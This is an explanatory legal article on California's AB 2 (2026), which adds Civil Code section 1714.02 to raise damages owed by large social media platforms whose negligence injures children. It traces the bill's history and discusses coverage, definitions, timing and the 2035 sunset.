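# California's 2026 law on damages for children harmed by negligent social media companies (AB 2)

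## What did California enact in September 2026?

Assembly Bill 2 (AB 2) is a California law that raises the damages a large social media company owes when its negligence injures a child. A company that loses such a case will owe either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages (the money value of the harm), whichever is larger. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Injuries to children* (2026), adds section 1714.02 to the state's Civil Code. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2035.

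Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology that day, at a children's museum in Sausalito, near San Francisco. Wiener (2026) described the ceremony as emotional in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*. Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, held his photograph beside Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote AB 2. Most of the attention went to other bills, and the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters gave AB 2 one sentence in its story that day. One of those other bills requires platforms either to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off entirely. Another limits the time minors may spend with chatbots, and a third puts a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16.

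### Negligence

AB 2 depends on a much older rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code. Subdivision (a), as it appears in the California Legislature's *2011 California Code* (2011), makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". "Want" here means lack, and lawyers call this lack negligence. Ordinary care is the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation, so someone can be negligent without intending harm.

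The rule is general and covers people such as drivers, shopkeepers, surgeons and neighbors. It also covers corporations, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Injuries to children* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, stresses. The Legislature has singled out only one industry in subdivision (a), to confirm that companies that design, distribute or market firearms are not exempt from ordinary care.

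A negligence claim has four parts, according to the California law firm Shouse Law: duty, breach, cause and damage. Suppose a landlord learns that a stair handrail has come loose and does nothing about it for a month. A tenant leans on the rail, falls and breaks a wrist. The landlord had a duty to the tenants to take ordinary care of the stairs, and breached it by leaving the rail loose when a careful landlord would have fixed it or closed the stairs. The loose rail caused the fall, and the broken wrist is the damage. A claim needs all four parts. If the tenant had tripped on a shoelace without touching the rail, the landlord would owe nothing, despite being just as careless, because the loose rail didn't cause the fall.

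Jurors hear a shorter version in the state's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). It has three items: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing that harm. Duty is not on the list because judges decide whether it exists. The plaintiff has to prove each item by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Section 1714 also has an exception for harm that people bring on themselves. If the tenant had been sliding down the banister for fun, a jury could reduce the award by the tenant's share of the blame.

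All of this applied to social media companies before AB 2, and families had already taken several of them to court over it.

### Damages and penalties

Arguments about AB 2 involve four kinds of payment that are easy to confuse, partly because the Legislature's title for the act uses the wrong term.

Actual damages compensate for a loss. If the tenant paid $9,000 for treatment, lost $3,000 in wages and suffered pain that a jury values at $8,000, the actual damages are $20,000. They are meant to return the injured person, as far as money can, to where they were before the fall. In an ordinary negligence case, the tenant can collect only actual damages.

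Statutory damages also go to the injured person, but a legislature sets the amount or the formula, and the result need not match the loss. Legislatures tend to use them where a loss is real but hard to measure in money, or where the ordinary award would be too small to change anyone's behavior. AB 2 calls both of its sums statutory damages, though lawyers would more often call the second treble damages. If California had a similar treble damages rule for landlords, the tenant with the $20,000 wrist injury would collect $60,000.

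Punitive damages are meant to punish, and in California a plaintiff can collect them only by proving malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence. A landlord who forgot about the handrail would not owe them, but one who knew that two earlier tenants had fallen and hid the reports from a safety inspector might. AB 2 lets a child collect more than the loss, as punitive damages do, but requires proof only of negligence.

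A civil penalty is also an amount fixed by statute, but it normally goes to the government. In New Mexico, for example, the attorney general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for misleading consumers about the safety of its products. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which works out to 75,000 violations.

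AB 2 uses the same figure of $5,000 per violation. Its official title, "Injuries to children: civil penalties", is misleading. The bill's first version, which Lowenthal introduced in December 2024, only stated an intent to create civil penalties, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 2* (2026). Lawmakers later changed "civil penalties" to "statutory damages" in the body of the bill but not in the title. The committee's staff treated the money as a remedy for the person whom a platform harmed as a minor, and nothing in the enacted text directs any of it to the state.

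### The text of section 1714.02

The section has five subdivisions and takes a minute or two to read.

Subdivision (a) applies when a platform breaches section 1714(a) and a child is hurt as a result. The company must then pay the larger of two sums. Paragraph (1) sets the first at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child. Paragraph (2) sets the second at three times the child's actual damages, with no limit.

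Summaries of the law often misstate the $1 million limit. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the new laws penalize large companies "up to $1 million per child", which implies that a company could owe no more than that. For a child with severe and lasting injuries, however, the second measure could come to far more than $1 million. The executive summary by the Senate committee's staff gives the amount as "$5,000 to $1 million per violation", but under the first measure each violation counts for $5,000 and the $1 million is a ceiling for each child.

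Subdivision (a) applies only if the child was injured. A child who used a carelessly designed app but was not harmed has no claim under AB 2, whereas some statutes that fix damages per violation let people collect without showing any harm. Under paragraph (1), an injured child does not seem to have to prove the full dollar value of the harm, since the $5,000 does not depend on the size of the loss. That could matter for injuries such as lost sleep or months of anxiety, which may be real but produce few bills.

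Subdivision (b) voids any waiver of rights under section 1714.02, including one in the terms of service that users accept when they open an account.

Subdivision (c) defines a child as anyone under 18. It takes its definition of "social media platform" from the Business and Professions Code, which roughly covers services where people set up profiles, connect with one another and post things for others to see, and adds a requirement of more than $100 million a year in gross revenues. The Legislature did not define "violation" or "injury". The lack of a definition for "violation" is the greater problem, because the $5,000 is multiplied by the number of violations, and courts will have to decide whether a violation is a feature, a day of use, a harmful episode or some other unit.

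Under subdivision (d), the section is "cumulative", meaning it adds to the duties and remedies under other law without removing any. A child who can prove malice may still ask for punitive damages, and the attorney general may still seek civil penalties under other statutes. It is less clear from the wording how the new sums combine with an ordinary award of actual damages, and no court has yet ruled on this.

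Subdivision (e) repeals the whole section on 1 January 2035, eight years after it takes effect. The Legislature would have to pass another law to keep the higher damages after that.

AB 2 does not let a winning family recover its lawyers' fees from the company, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, which for most families means giving up a share of the award.

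### The findings and the closing clauses

Section 1714.02 is the second of the act's four sections. The other three are also law but do not go into the Civil Code.

The California Legislature set out five findings in section 1. The first is that section 1714 already makes social media platforms financially responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The second is that children are "uniquely vulnerable" on these platforms. The third is that the biggest platforms "invent and deploy features they know injure large numbers of children", and that some of those features have contributed to deaths. The fourth is that parents, schools and taxpayers are unfairly paying for the injuries. The fifth is that the purpose of heightened damages is to prevent injuries "from occurring to children in the first place".

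Findings like these explain why lawmakers acted. They are not evidence against any particular company, and a family in court would still have to prove its own case. The third and fifth findings are about platforms that know they are hurting children, while subdivision (a) requires only a lack of ordinary care. A company that did not know its product was harmful, but should have, would therefore owe the same sums as one that knew. A defense lawyer might argue that the findings narrow the law to knowing conduct, but that argument looks hard to win because subdivision (a) refers directly to section 1714(a), which has never required knowledge of the harm.

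Similarly, the fourth finding includes schools and taxpayers among those who bear the costs, but both sums in subdivision (a) are tied to the individual child, and the act sets aside no money for a school district that hired more counselors.

Section 3 is a standard severability clause. If a court strikes down one part of the act, or one way of applying it, the rest stays in effect wherever it can work alone. Lawmakers had some reason to include the clause, since industry groups had argued that the bill conflicted with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post.

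Section 4 makes the act prospective and excludes any case "pending on or before January 1, 2027". Families already in court when the law takes effect cannot use it in those cases.

### No new ground for suing

AB 2 changes the damages in a negligence case but not what a family must prove to establish liability. The family still has to show that the platform owed a duty, that it failed to take ordinary care, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the child's injury. Section 1714.02 applies only if the family proves all three. A platform that took ordinary care owes nothing under AB 2, even if a child was seriously harmed while using it.

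The Senate committee's staff wrote that AB 2 "does not create a new cause of action", or legal ground for suing. Lowenthal likewise told the committee that the added damages would apply to platforms that a court finds liable "under current law". Press accounts obscured this by suggesting that companies were not liable before. Wiener described AB 2 as making companies "financially liable" if they fail to protect children from harm, and CalMatters described it as making them liable if their platforms harm a child, without mentioning negligence.

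Opponents told the committee that the bill would regulate speech by requiring platforms to exercise ordinary care toward teenagers. The staff answered that platforms already owe ordinary care to all their users. The text supports the staff, since the only duty mentioned in section 1714.02 is the existing one. The opponents' worry makes more sense as a prediction about behavior, because a company facing three times the damages may restrict what teenagers can see or do even though its legal duty has not changed.

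Lowenthal was also counting on companies to react, but he hoped they would make their products safer. The law on addictive features sets direct requirements, so a platform that keeps autoplay on for a 14-year-old will be breaking it even if the child isn't harmed. AB 2 doesn't ban any features or require any safety measures. It lets each company decide how to run its platform, but increases what the company must pay if a jury later finds that its carelessness harmed a child.

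## How did the bill reach its final form?

California lawmakers began trying in 2022 to make social media companies pay for harm to children. That year's bill, AB 2408, would have banned any feature that a platform knew, or should have known, was addicting children. It died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state. Later bills differed in who could sue, how much fault a plaintiff had to prove and how much a company would owe. The text that passed in 2026 is close to a version that the Assembly approved in 2024 and the Senate then cut down.

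### SB 287 and the safe harbor

State Senator Nancy Skinner introduced SB 287 on 2 February 2023. Its successive texts appear in CalMatters' *SB 287* (2023). The bill would have banned designs, algorithms and features that a platform knew, or with reasonable care should have known, caused children any of several listed harms, such as self-injury, eating disorders and addiction to the platform. A company that broke the ban knowingly and willfully would have owed up to $250,000 per violation plus the other side's legal fees. A platform that only should have known of the harm would still have broken the law, but would not have owed this penalty.

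Companies could also avoid liability altogether through a safe harbor if they audited their features at least once a quarter and corrected, within 30 days, anything an audit found to pose more than a trivial risk. Ed Howard of the Children's Advocacy Institute, a supporter of the 2022 bill, saw this as protection for the companies. But a representative of the trade group NetChoice called it a "trap where the websites must create the legal case against themselves", as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Let Parents Sue Social Media Gets Second Try* reported. The objection had merit, because a company that found a risk and missed the 30-day deadline would have documented its own knowledge. AB 2 has no safe harbor, so auditing its features gives a company no immunity, though it could offer the audits in court as evidence of ordinary care.

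Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, backed SB 287 from the first day. Its press release, *Child Advocacy Organizations Pledge Support for Landmark California Bill* (2023), presented the bill as a way for families to hold companies liable. Skinner's bill allowed this for ten weeks, until an amendment on 13 April 2023 limited the right to sue to the Attorney General and certain local public attorneys. Amendments in May lowered the protected age from under 18 to under 16 and removed most of the wording about content. For example, the bill had covered features that caused children to "receive content" helping them buy drugs, and now covered features that caused them to buy drugs. The new wording was probably a response to Section 230, because it made a platform's liability depend less on what other users had posted.

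The industry was not persuaded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had already written to Skinner to oppose the bill (CCIA 2023). The bill-tracking service LegiScan records that SB 287 "died on file" on 1 February 2024 (*CA SB287*, 2023). Legislative staff have given conflicting accounts of where it stopped. Assembly staff wrote in 2024 that it reached the Senate floor and nobody brought it up for a vote, while Senate staff wrote in 2026 that the Appropriations Committee held it. The recorded status fits the Assembly's account better.

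Skinner had put much the same proposal into a second bill, SB 680, which an Assembly committee held in September 2023 (CalMatters, *SB 680*, 2023). Josh Lowenthal was one of SB 680's two coauthors (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB680*, 2023).

### AB 3172

Lowenthal introduced his own bill, AB 3172, two weeks after SB 287 died. CalMatters' *AB 3172* (2024) has each version. The first was a placeholder about how state agencies keep personal information, and the real proposal replaced it on 21 March 2024. Lowenthal dropped Skinner's list of harms, her audits and her ban on features, and relied on section 1714 instead. The bill already had the two sums that appear in AB 2. It closely followed a recently proposed ballot measure, according to a staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3172 (Lowenthal)* (2024).

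Opponents noticed that the March text, read literally, let a child collect $5,000 per violation without having been harmed. Lowenthal said this was not his intention and amended the bill in April. The new version made the money depend on a violation of section 1714(a), gave the child the larger of the two sums and moved the provision into a separate section, 1714.02. The Assembly passed it 65–0 on 20 May.

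The bill then lost most of its force in the Senate. In late June, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3172 (Lowenthal)* (2024) described the bill as increasing "the remedies that children may seek". The committee approved it 11–0, but with amendments that took those remedies away from children. As amended on 2 July, the bill allowed only the Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney to seek the money, which became a civil penalty. The child would receive at least 51 percent of it, but only if one of these officials chose to bring a case.

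Earlier versions of the bill had not needed a fiscal review. Once the amendments gave enforcement to prosecutors, the state Department of Justice expected to spend about $500,000 a year on another lawyer and a legal secretary. The bill went to the Senate Appropriations Committee the day after the amendments.

That committee approved the bill 5–1 on 15 August and weakened it further. A platform would now owe the penalty only if it "knowingly and willfully" failed to take ordinary care. The limit on the $5,000 penalties fell from $1 million per child to $250,000, although the alternative of three times actual damages remained, without a limit. The 51 percent share would go to a new Safe Social Media Fund instead of to the injured child, and the fund could pay for campaigns to teach adolescents about safe use.

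The change in the standard of fault was probably the most damaging. Under the August text, a company that should have noticed a danger but did not would have owed no extra damages, and prosecutors would have had to prove what its managers knew and chose to do. Families could still have sued for negligence, but only for ordinary damages.

On 31 August 2024, at the end of the session, Senator Lena Gonzalez had the bill moved to the inactive file, where it died without a full Senate vote. The legislative history doesn't include a reason. The bill's backers may have decided that the August version was not worth passing, which would fit what Lowenthal did next.

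### AB 2

Lowenthal introduced AB 2 in December 2024 with only a statement of intent. In March 2025 he replaced that with the text of AB 3172 as it had left its first committee in April 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2025). The earlier text would again let families sue, require them to prove only negligence, and return the limit to $1 million per child.

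Lowenthal amended the bill on 3 April 2025 to make clear that the platform must have caused an injury to a child. The committee's staff had described the planned changes as technical, but the amended text, which CalMatters reproduces, also dropped a phrase that the staff's draft had kept, making platforms liable for the new sums "in addition to any other remedy". The phrase had been in every version of the proposal since March 2024, and it would have helped a family argue that the child should receive both an ordinary award and the statutory damages. Without it, a family has to rely on the "cumulative" clause in subdivision (d). Staff do not seem to have noticed the deletion, because the Senate's floor analysis of August 2026 still included the phrase in its summary of the bill. California courts sometimes consult such analyses when a statute is unclear, so the mistake could come up in a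 future dispute over damages.

The Assembly passed AB 2 on 12 May 2025 by a vote of 66–0, with 13 members not voting, according to the official roll call. Some accounts give the vote as 61–0.

The bill then stalled for almost a year. Lowenthal canceled two hearings before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2025, and the committee postponed another in July. On 27 April 2026, the Senate withdrew the bill from that committee. It then sent the bill through an additional committee, on privacy and digital technologies, which approved it 6–0 on 15 June. The Judiciary Committee approved it 11–0 on 30 June.

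On 22 June Lowenthal amended the bill to move the cutoff for pending cases from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027. The delay made some change of date natural, but this one also excluded families who sued during 2026 and whose cases are still open at the end of the year. A second amendment, on 2 July, added an expiry date. Judiciary Committee staff wrote that Lowenthal "has agreed to an eight-year sunset", which sounds like a concession, though they did not name anyone who had asked for it.

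In August the bill returned to the Appropriations Committee, where AB 2408 had died and AB 3172 had been scaled back. The committee approved it 4–0 without amendments. Its staff wrote that a violation would count as a deceptive practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties, but no version of AB 2 contains such a provision.

The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 27 August 2026, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 73–0 the next day. Nobody voted against AB 2 in either house or in any committee. The main versions of the proposal compare as follows:

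| Version | Who may sue for the added money | Standard of fault | Sums | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 287, May 2023 | Attorney General and certain local public attorneys | Knowing and willful violation | Up to $250,000 per violation | No end date |
| AB 3172, April 2024 | The injured child | Negligence | Larger of $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages | No end date |
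| AB 3172, July 2024 | Public prosecutors | Negligence | Same sums, at least 51% to the child | No end date |
| AB 3172, August 2024 | Public prosecutors | Knowing and willful failure of care | Larger of $5,000 per violation (up to $250,000) or three times actual damages, at least 51% to a state fund | No end date |
| AB 2, April 2025 | The injured child | Negligence | Larger of $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages | No end date |
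| AB 2, as signed | The injured child | Negligence | Same as April 2025 | Until 1 January 2035 |

### Supporters and opponents

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 2, as it had AB 3172. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. The Los Angeles County Office of Education co-sponsored the bill in 2025 and argued that social media companies should meet the same standard of care as schools and other institutions that serve young people. The California School Boards Association, the Consumer Federation of California and several parents' groups also supported the bill.

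Some support came from the right. The Children's Advocacy Institute quoted Fred Whitaker, a former chair of the Orange County Republican Party, who had written in favor of the 2024 bill. He argued that companies could avoid any liability under it if they would "simply exercise reasonable care not to harm children".

Five of the six main opponents were business groups: TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the Civil Justice Association of California. The sixth was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends free expression and privacy online. Between them, they argued that federal law and the First Amendment barred the bill, that research had not shown social media to cause the harms in question, and that companies would respond by shutting teenagers out. TechNet also told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that combining a vague duty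 with damages "decoupled from a plaintiff's actual harm" would bring a flood of frivolous lawsuits.

The committee's staff doubted this in April 2025. They expected many claims to face "steep uphill climbs" and thought the financial risk to platforms was "arguably quite minimal". If they were right, the opponents had less to fear, but the bill would have done little to change how companies behave.

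### Why this bill passed

The bill histories and staff analyses don't explain why AB 2 succeeded where AB 3172 had failed. The Assembly passed both bills without a vote against, but the Senate treated them differently, most likely because of what happened in court in between. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. Staff in both houses noticed the verdict. In August 2026, Assembly staff repeated much of their 2025 analysis word for word, but added that "recent litigation that has resulted in liability and in major settlements" supports the view that such claims can survive Section 230. After the verdict, it was harder to argue that negligence law did not apply to these companies.

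AB 2 also had stronger political backing than AB 3172. Lowenthal was the only author of AB 3172, according to LegiScan's *CA AB3172* (2024). LegiScan's *CA AB2* (2026) lists four others alongside him, including Joe Patterson, a Republican, and Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. AB 2 also left enforcement to families, so the state did not have to hire lawyers to bring the cases.

The expiry date may have reassured some senators, but all six organizations opposing the bill were still against it in mid-August 2026, six weeks after Lowenthal had added the date.

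## Which companies, children and lawsuits does it cover?

Lawmakers took AB 2's definition of a social media platform from an older statute with a different purpose, and it is unclear whether a few well-known services meet it. The law's two sentences on timing do not directly address children whose injuries began before 2027, although many of the first claims will probably involve such injuries.

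### The definition of a platform

The definition comes from AB 587, a 2022 law that makes social media companies report regularly to the state on their terms of service. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section § 22675*, a service must have users in California and be "public or semipublic", which leaves out workplace tools open only to a business's own employees and affiliates. It must also meet two criteria.

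The first criterion is that "a substantial function" of the service, though not necessarily the main one, is to connect users so that they can interact socially. Offering email or direct messaging is not enough on its own.

The second is that the service lets users set up a public or semipublic profile, build a list of other users with whom they share a social connection, and post content that other users can see. A service that lacks any one of these features falls outside the definition. But the service only has to offer them, so a child who watched videos and never posted anything or added a friend could still have a claim.

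The law firm Baker McKenzie thought these criteria might cover social networks, multiplayer games, dating apps and discussion boards, as well as marketplaces and streaming services with a social component.

X, formerly Twitter, challenged AB 587 in court, and the state gave up key parts of it in a settlement. In a blog post about the settlement, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that some of the surviving provisions are also unconstitutional (Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*). The dispute should not affect AB 2, which takes only the definition from AB 587 and none of the reporting duties. If the Legislature later rewrites section 22675, the old wording will probably still govern AB 2, because California courts usually read a reference to a specific section as a reference to its text when the reference was made.

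### Nine services

The reports that companies filed under AB 587 give some idea of how they read the definition. *AB587 Revisited*, a review by the civil rights group the Anti-Defamation League, lists Discord, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Roblox, Snap, YouTube and X among those that filed in 2024, and also discusses a report from TikTok. A company might file just to avoid the daily fines, so filing doesn't amount to admitting that it meets the definition, but the company would find it awkward to argue otherwise in court.

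| Service | Fit with the definition | Revenue | Does AB 2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Profiles, followers, posts and comments | Meta: $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from ads on Facebook and Instagram | Yes |
| TikTok | Same features, though the main feed is mostly strangers' videos | Estimated $23 billion in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Snapchat | Friend lists and public posts as well as private messages | Snap reported under AB 587, which has a $100 million line | Almost certainly |
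| Discord | Friend lists and group chat rooms | Reported under AB 587 | Very likely |
| Reddit | Profiles and message boards; following other users is a minor feature | Reported under AB 587 | Likely |
| Roblox | Games, with chat and friend lists | $4.9 billion in 2025 | Likely |
| YouTube | Profiles, uploads and comments, but the company disputes the label | $40.3 billion from ads in 2025 | Likely |
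| WhatsApp | Mostly private messages | Meta does not report it separately | Doubtful |
| AI companion app | Users talk to software, not to each other | Varies | Usually not |

The revenue figures for Meta, YouTube and TikTok come from California Senate Judiciary Committee staff, and the Roblox figure comes from the company's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*.

YouTube has the most to gain from a dispute over the definition. About 90 percent of American teenagers use it, more than any other platform, and the company has long denied that it is social media. YouTube's *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report*, which covers the summer of 2023, opens by saying that YouTube does not meet the definition and is reporting voluntarily. Its lawyers made a similar argument at the 2026 Los Angeles trial, according to Fortune (2026). After the jury found against the company, a Google spokesman called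 YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The verdict did not settle whether YouTube is social media. Negligence law applies to every kind of company, so the jury could hold YouTube liable without deciding that question. The question will matter much more under AB 2, because YouTube could avoid tripled damages by showing that it falls outside section 22675.

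A court would probably find that AB 2 covers YouTube, because users upload videos, comment on them and talk to each other in live chats, and social interaction only has to be *a* substantial function of the platform. YouTube has a strong incentive to contest this. Its lawyers could argue that most people go there to watch videos, and that subscribing to a channel is one-sided and creates no shared "social connection". But the argument about subscriptions would also apply to followers on TikTok and Instagram, and it is hard to believe that the Legislature meant to exclude those platforms.

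AB 2 does not exempt video game platforms, though Roblox could argue that it is a games company rather than a social media company. The cyberbullying chapter of the California Business and Professions Code does exempt platforms whose primary function is to let users play video games. But Roblox's *Q1-Q2 2024 California AB 587 Transparency Report* describes the service as "an immersive platform for connection and communication". Its users uploaded about 543 billion pieces of content in those six months, much of it text chat. Roblox was still filing these reports for the second half of 2025, according to Maynard in *Roblox's California and New York Transparency Reports Are Live*.

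WhatsApp is a less clear case. Private messaging alone does not count, but WhatsApp also has large groups, status updates and channels that broadcast to followers. A family would have to show that these make social interaction a substantial function of the app. A section of the California Civil Code on child sexual abuse material uses the same definition but exempts stand-alone messaging services with end-to-end encryption. Lawmakers probably wrote that exemption because they thought the definition might otherwise cover such services, and they left it out of AB 2.

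A typical AI companion app does not meet the first criterion, because its users talk to a chatbot rather than to each other. California regulates companion chatbots in a separate chapter of its Business and Professions Code. An app where users also share characters, follow one another and comment might qualify. If a chatbot built into Instagram injured a child, AB 2 could apply, because it covers any injury that a platform negligently causes, including through features that are not social.

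### The $100 million line

The largest platforms easily exceed the revenue threshold. The threshold matters more for mid-sized apps and small services with rich owners, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether either group is covered.

AB 2 covers a social media platform that "generates" more than $100 million a year in gross revenues. Read literally, this means the platform's own revenue. Two earlier laws use different wording that AB 2 could have copied. AB 587 exempts a social media *company* that made less than $100 million, and the law firm ZwillGen pointed out that it doesn't require the money to come from the company's social media platforms. The cyberbullying chapter counts the revenue of the business that controls the platform.

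However, AB 2 makes the "platform" liable for damages, which only a person or a company can pay, so a court could conclude that the word covers the company as well as the service. Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue launches a photo-sharing app that carries no ads yet, and its careless design injures a 14-year-old. AB 2 applies from the day of the launch if the company's revenue counts, but the child gets only ordinary damages if the app's revenue alone counts. The literal reading, which counts only the app's revenue, seems somewhat stronger, although counting the company's revenue better fits the aim of influencing companies that can afford to make changes. Another section of the California Civil Code defines a platform in the same words as AB 2, so a ruling on either law could help settle the meaning in both.

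The law's text doesn't limit the count to money earned in California, so worldwide revenue probably counts. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a platform can lose money every year and still exceed the threshold.

AB 2 also does not specify which year's revenue counts, whereas AB 587 and the cyberbullying chapter both use the preceding calendar year. A platform might earn $80 million in the year a child is hurt and $150 million in the year of the trial. The year of the injury is the more natural choice because that is when the company failed to take care, but the company and the family could each argue for the year that favors them.

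### Who counts as a child

AB 2 defines a child as anyone under 18, whereas the law on addictive features protects only users under 16. AB 2's cutoff can treat people hurt in the same event differently. In 2017, two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in a car going 113 miles an hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Parents of two of them sued Snap, in a case that became important for Section 230. If AB 2 had been in force, it could have raised the damages for the 17-year-olds but not for the 20-year-old.

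The platform does not have to know that the user is a child. Opponents objected to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this would in effect force companies to check everyone's age. They had also told the Assembly privacy committee that a company could ban under-18s, take steps to keep them out, and still be liable to a teenager who got in. They are right that the definition depends on the child's real age. But the family would still have to prove negligence, and a company that had made a serious effort to keep children out would have a better defense than one that had asked for a birth date and accepted any answer.

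Companies may also find it harder to plead ignorance of a user's age. A 2025 law, AB 1043, sets up a system that sends app developers a signal showing a user's age bracket. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age, even if the developer deliberately ignores it.

AB 2 does not require the child to have an account or even to use the platform. Subdivision (a) refers to "injury to a child", so it might cover a girl whose classmates harass her through an app she has never used. Such a claim would face other problems, including Section 230.

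It is also unclear whether the child must live in California. The definition requires the platform to have users in the state but does not mention where the injured child lives. California courts presume that state laws do not apply to events outside the state. A family in Nevada could respond that the careless design work took place in California, where Meta, Google and Snap all have their headquarters.

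### Adults, deaths and terms of service

A person who was hurt as a child can sue as an adult. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the remedy as one for "a person who was harmed as a minor". Fortune (2026) reported that the woman who won the Los Angeles trial was 20 when the verdict came. Her case concerned her use of social media as a child. An adult who won under AB 2 could probably recover damages for the later effects of a childhood injury, such as treatment at 22 for an eating disorder that began at 16. Harm from using the app after turning 18 would not count.

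California normally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury, but for an injured child the two years start at 18. Most children therefore have until their 20th birthday, and sometimes longer if they could not reasonably have discovered the cause of the injury earlier. A company might argue for a shorter limit on the money that AB 2 adds, because California allows only one year for claims to a statutory penalty and its courts have treated some mandatory multiples of damages as penalties. If a court agreed, many claims for the added money would expire at 19, while the ordinary negligence claim would last until 20.

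When a child dies, the child's estate can pursue the claim the child would have had. The parents may also sue for wrongful death, but that claim is for their own loss. AB 2 triples "the child's actual damages", so a company would argue that the parents' grief and financial losses should not be tripled.

Some families will also face an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Roblox's 2024 terms of use had one. AB 2 voids any waiver of its protections, but a company would argue that arbitration changes only who hears the claim. Federal law also generally protects such clauses from state interference. Children have another way to avoid arbitration, because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts.

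### Cases already pending and injuries before 2027

Section 4 of the act excludes cases pending on or before 1 January 2027 and makes the act prospective. California courts would have presumed it was prospective anyway, because Section 3 of the Civil Code makes the code's provisions non-retroactive unless they expressly state otherwise.

The California Supreme Court applied that presumption to damages in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988). A young man had injured himself in 1980 while making fireworks. In 1986, before his case came to trial, voters limited what each defendant in an injury case could owe for pain and suffering. The court held that the new limit did not apply to injuries from before the vote. The same principle applies to AB 2, although this time the injured children, rather than the defendants, will want the new rule.

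AB 2 cannot apply to a suit that is still pending at the end of 2026. This would exclude the Los Angeles case if it is still open then; Meta and YouTube were challenging the verdict on appeal that summer. Even if an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2028, AB 2 would not apply, because it would be the same case. The thousands of other suits already on file are in the same position.

A family could try dropping its suit and filing a new one in 2027, so that the new case was not pending on the cutoff date. California plaintiffs can usually do this before trial if they are still within the time limit. But the company would call this an evasion, and if the injury was old, the family would still have to overcome the rule that the act is prospective. A family suing for the first time in 2027 should have no trouble with the cutoff, even if its case joins the coordinated California cases, because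 each suit in that group remains separate.

If a platform injured a 15-year-old boy in 2025 and his parents first sued in March 2027, their case would not have been pending on the cutoff date. The parents could argue that by excluding pending cases, the Legislature implied that AB 2 covers cases filed later, whatever the date of the injury. They could add that if AB 2 covered only conduct after 2026, the Legislature would have had little reason to mention pending cases.

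The company has the better argument. In *Evangelatos*, the court looked at when the injury happened rather than when the trial took place. The Legislature found that the higher damages are meant to prevent injuries, and they cannot prevent one that happened in 2025. On this reading, excluding pending cases still has a purpose, because it stops families who sued in 2026 from adding harm from 2027 to their suits and claiming the higher damages for it. The boy could still sue for negligence, but he would probably receive only ordinary damages.

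**Injuries spanning 2026 and 2027** may be the most common claims in the law's first years. Suppose a girl joins a platform at 13 in January 2026, begins losing sleep that autumn, develops an eating disorder in mid-2027, and sues in 2028. The company would argue that she suffered one continuous injury, which began before the law took effect, while her lawyers would argue that the company was still careless in 2027 and caused a new injury.

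California's law on time limits offers her some support. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which involved a series of allegedly improper charges for copies, the state Supreme Court held that each recurring wrong can start its own limitations period. If a court applied that idea here, the jury would have to separate the harm the platform caused before 2027 from the harm it caused from 2027 onward. If the jury put her losses at $300,000 and traced $200,000 of that to the platform's conduct in 2027, on the simplest reading she would receive three times the later losses, or $600,000, plus $100,000 for the earlier ones. Both sides would hire experts to divide a gradual illness by calendar year, which would be hard for any expert to do.

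### Suits still open in 2035

Section 1714.02 expires on 1 January 2035, and the Legislature did not include a saving clause, the usual provision for keeping an expired law in force for existing cases. Without one, some families could lose damages under the section even after winning at trial.

California courts have long held that when a claim rests entirely on a statute, repealing the statute ends every pending case under it unless the Legislature has provided otherwise, a rule the state Supreme Court restated in *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977). Cases on appeal count as pending because their judgments are not yet final. The negligence claim would survive, because it does not depend on AB 2. But a family that won triple damages in 2033 and was still defending them on appeal in January 2035 could have the award reduced to ordinary damages.

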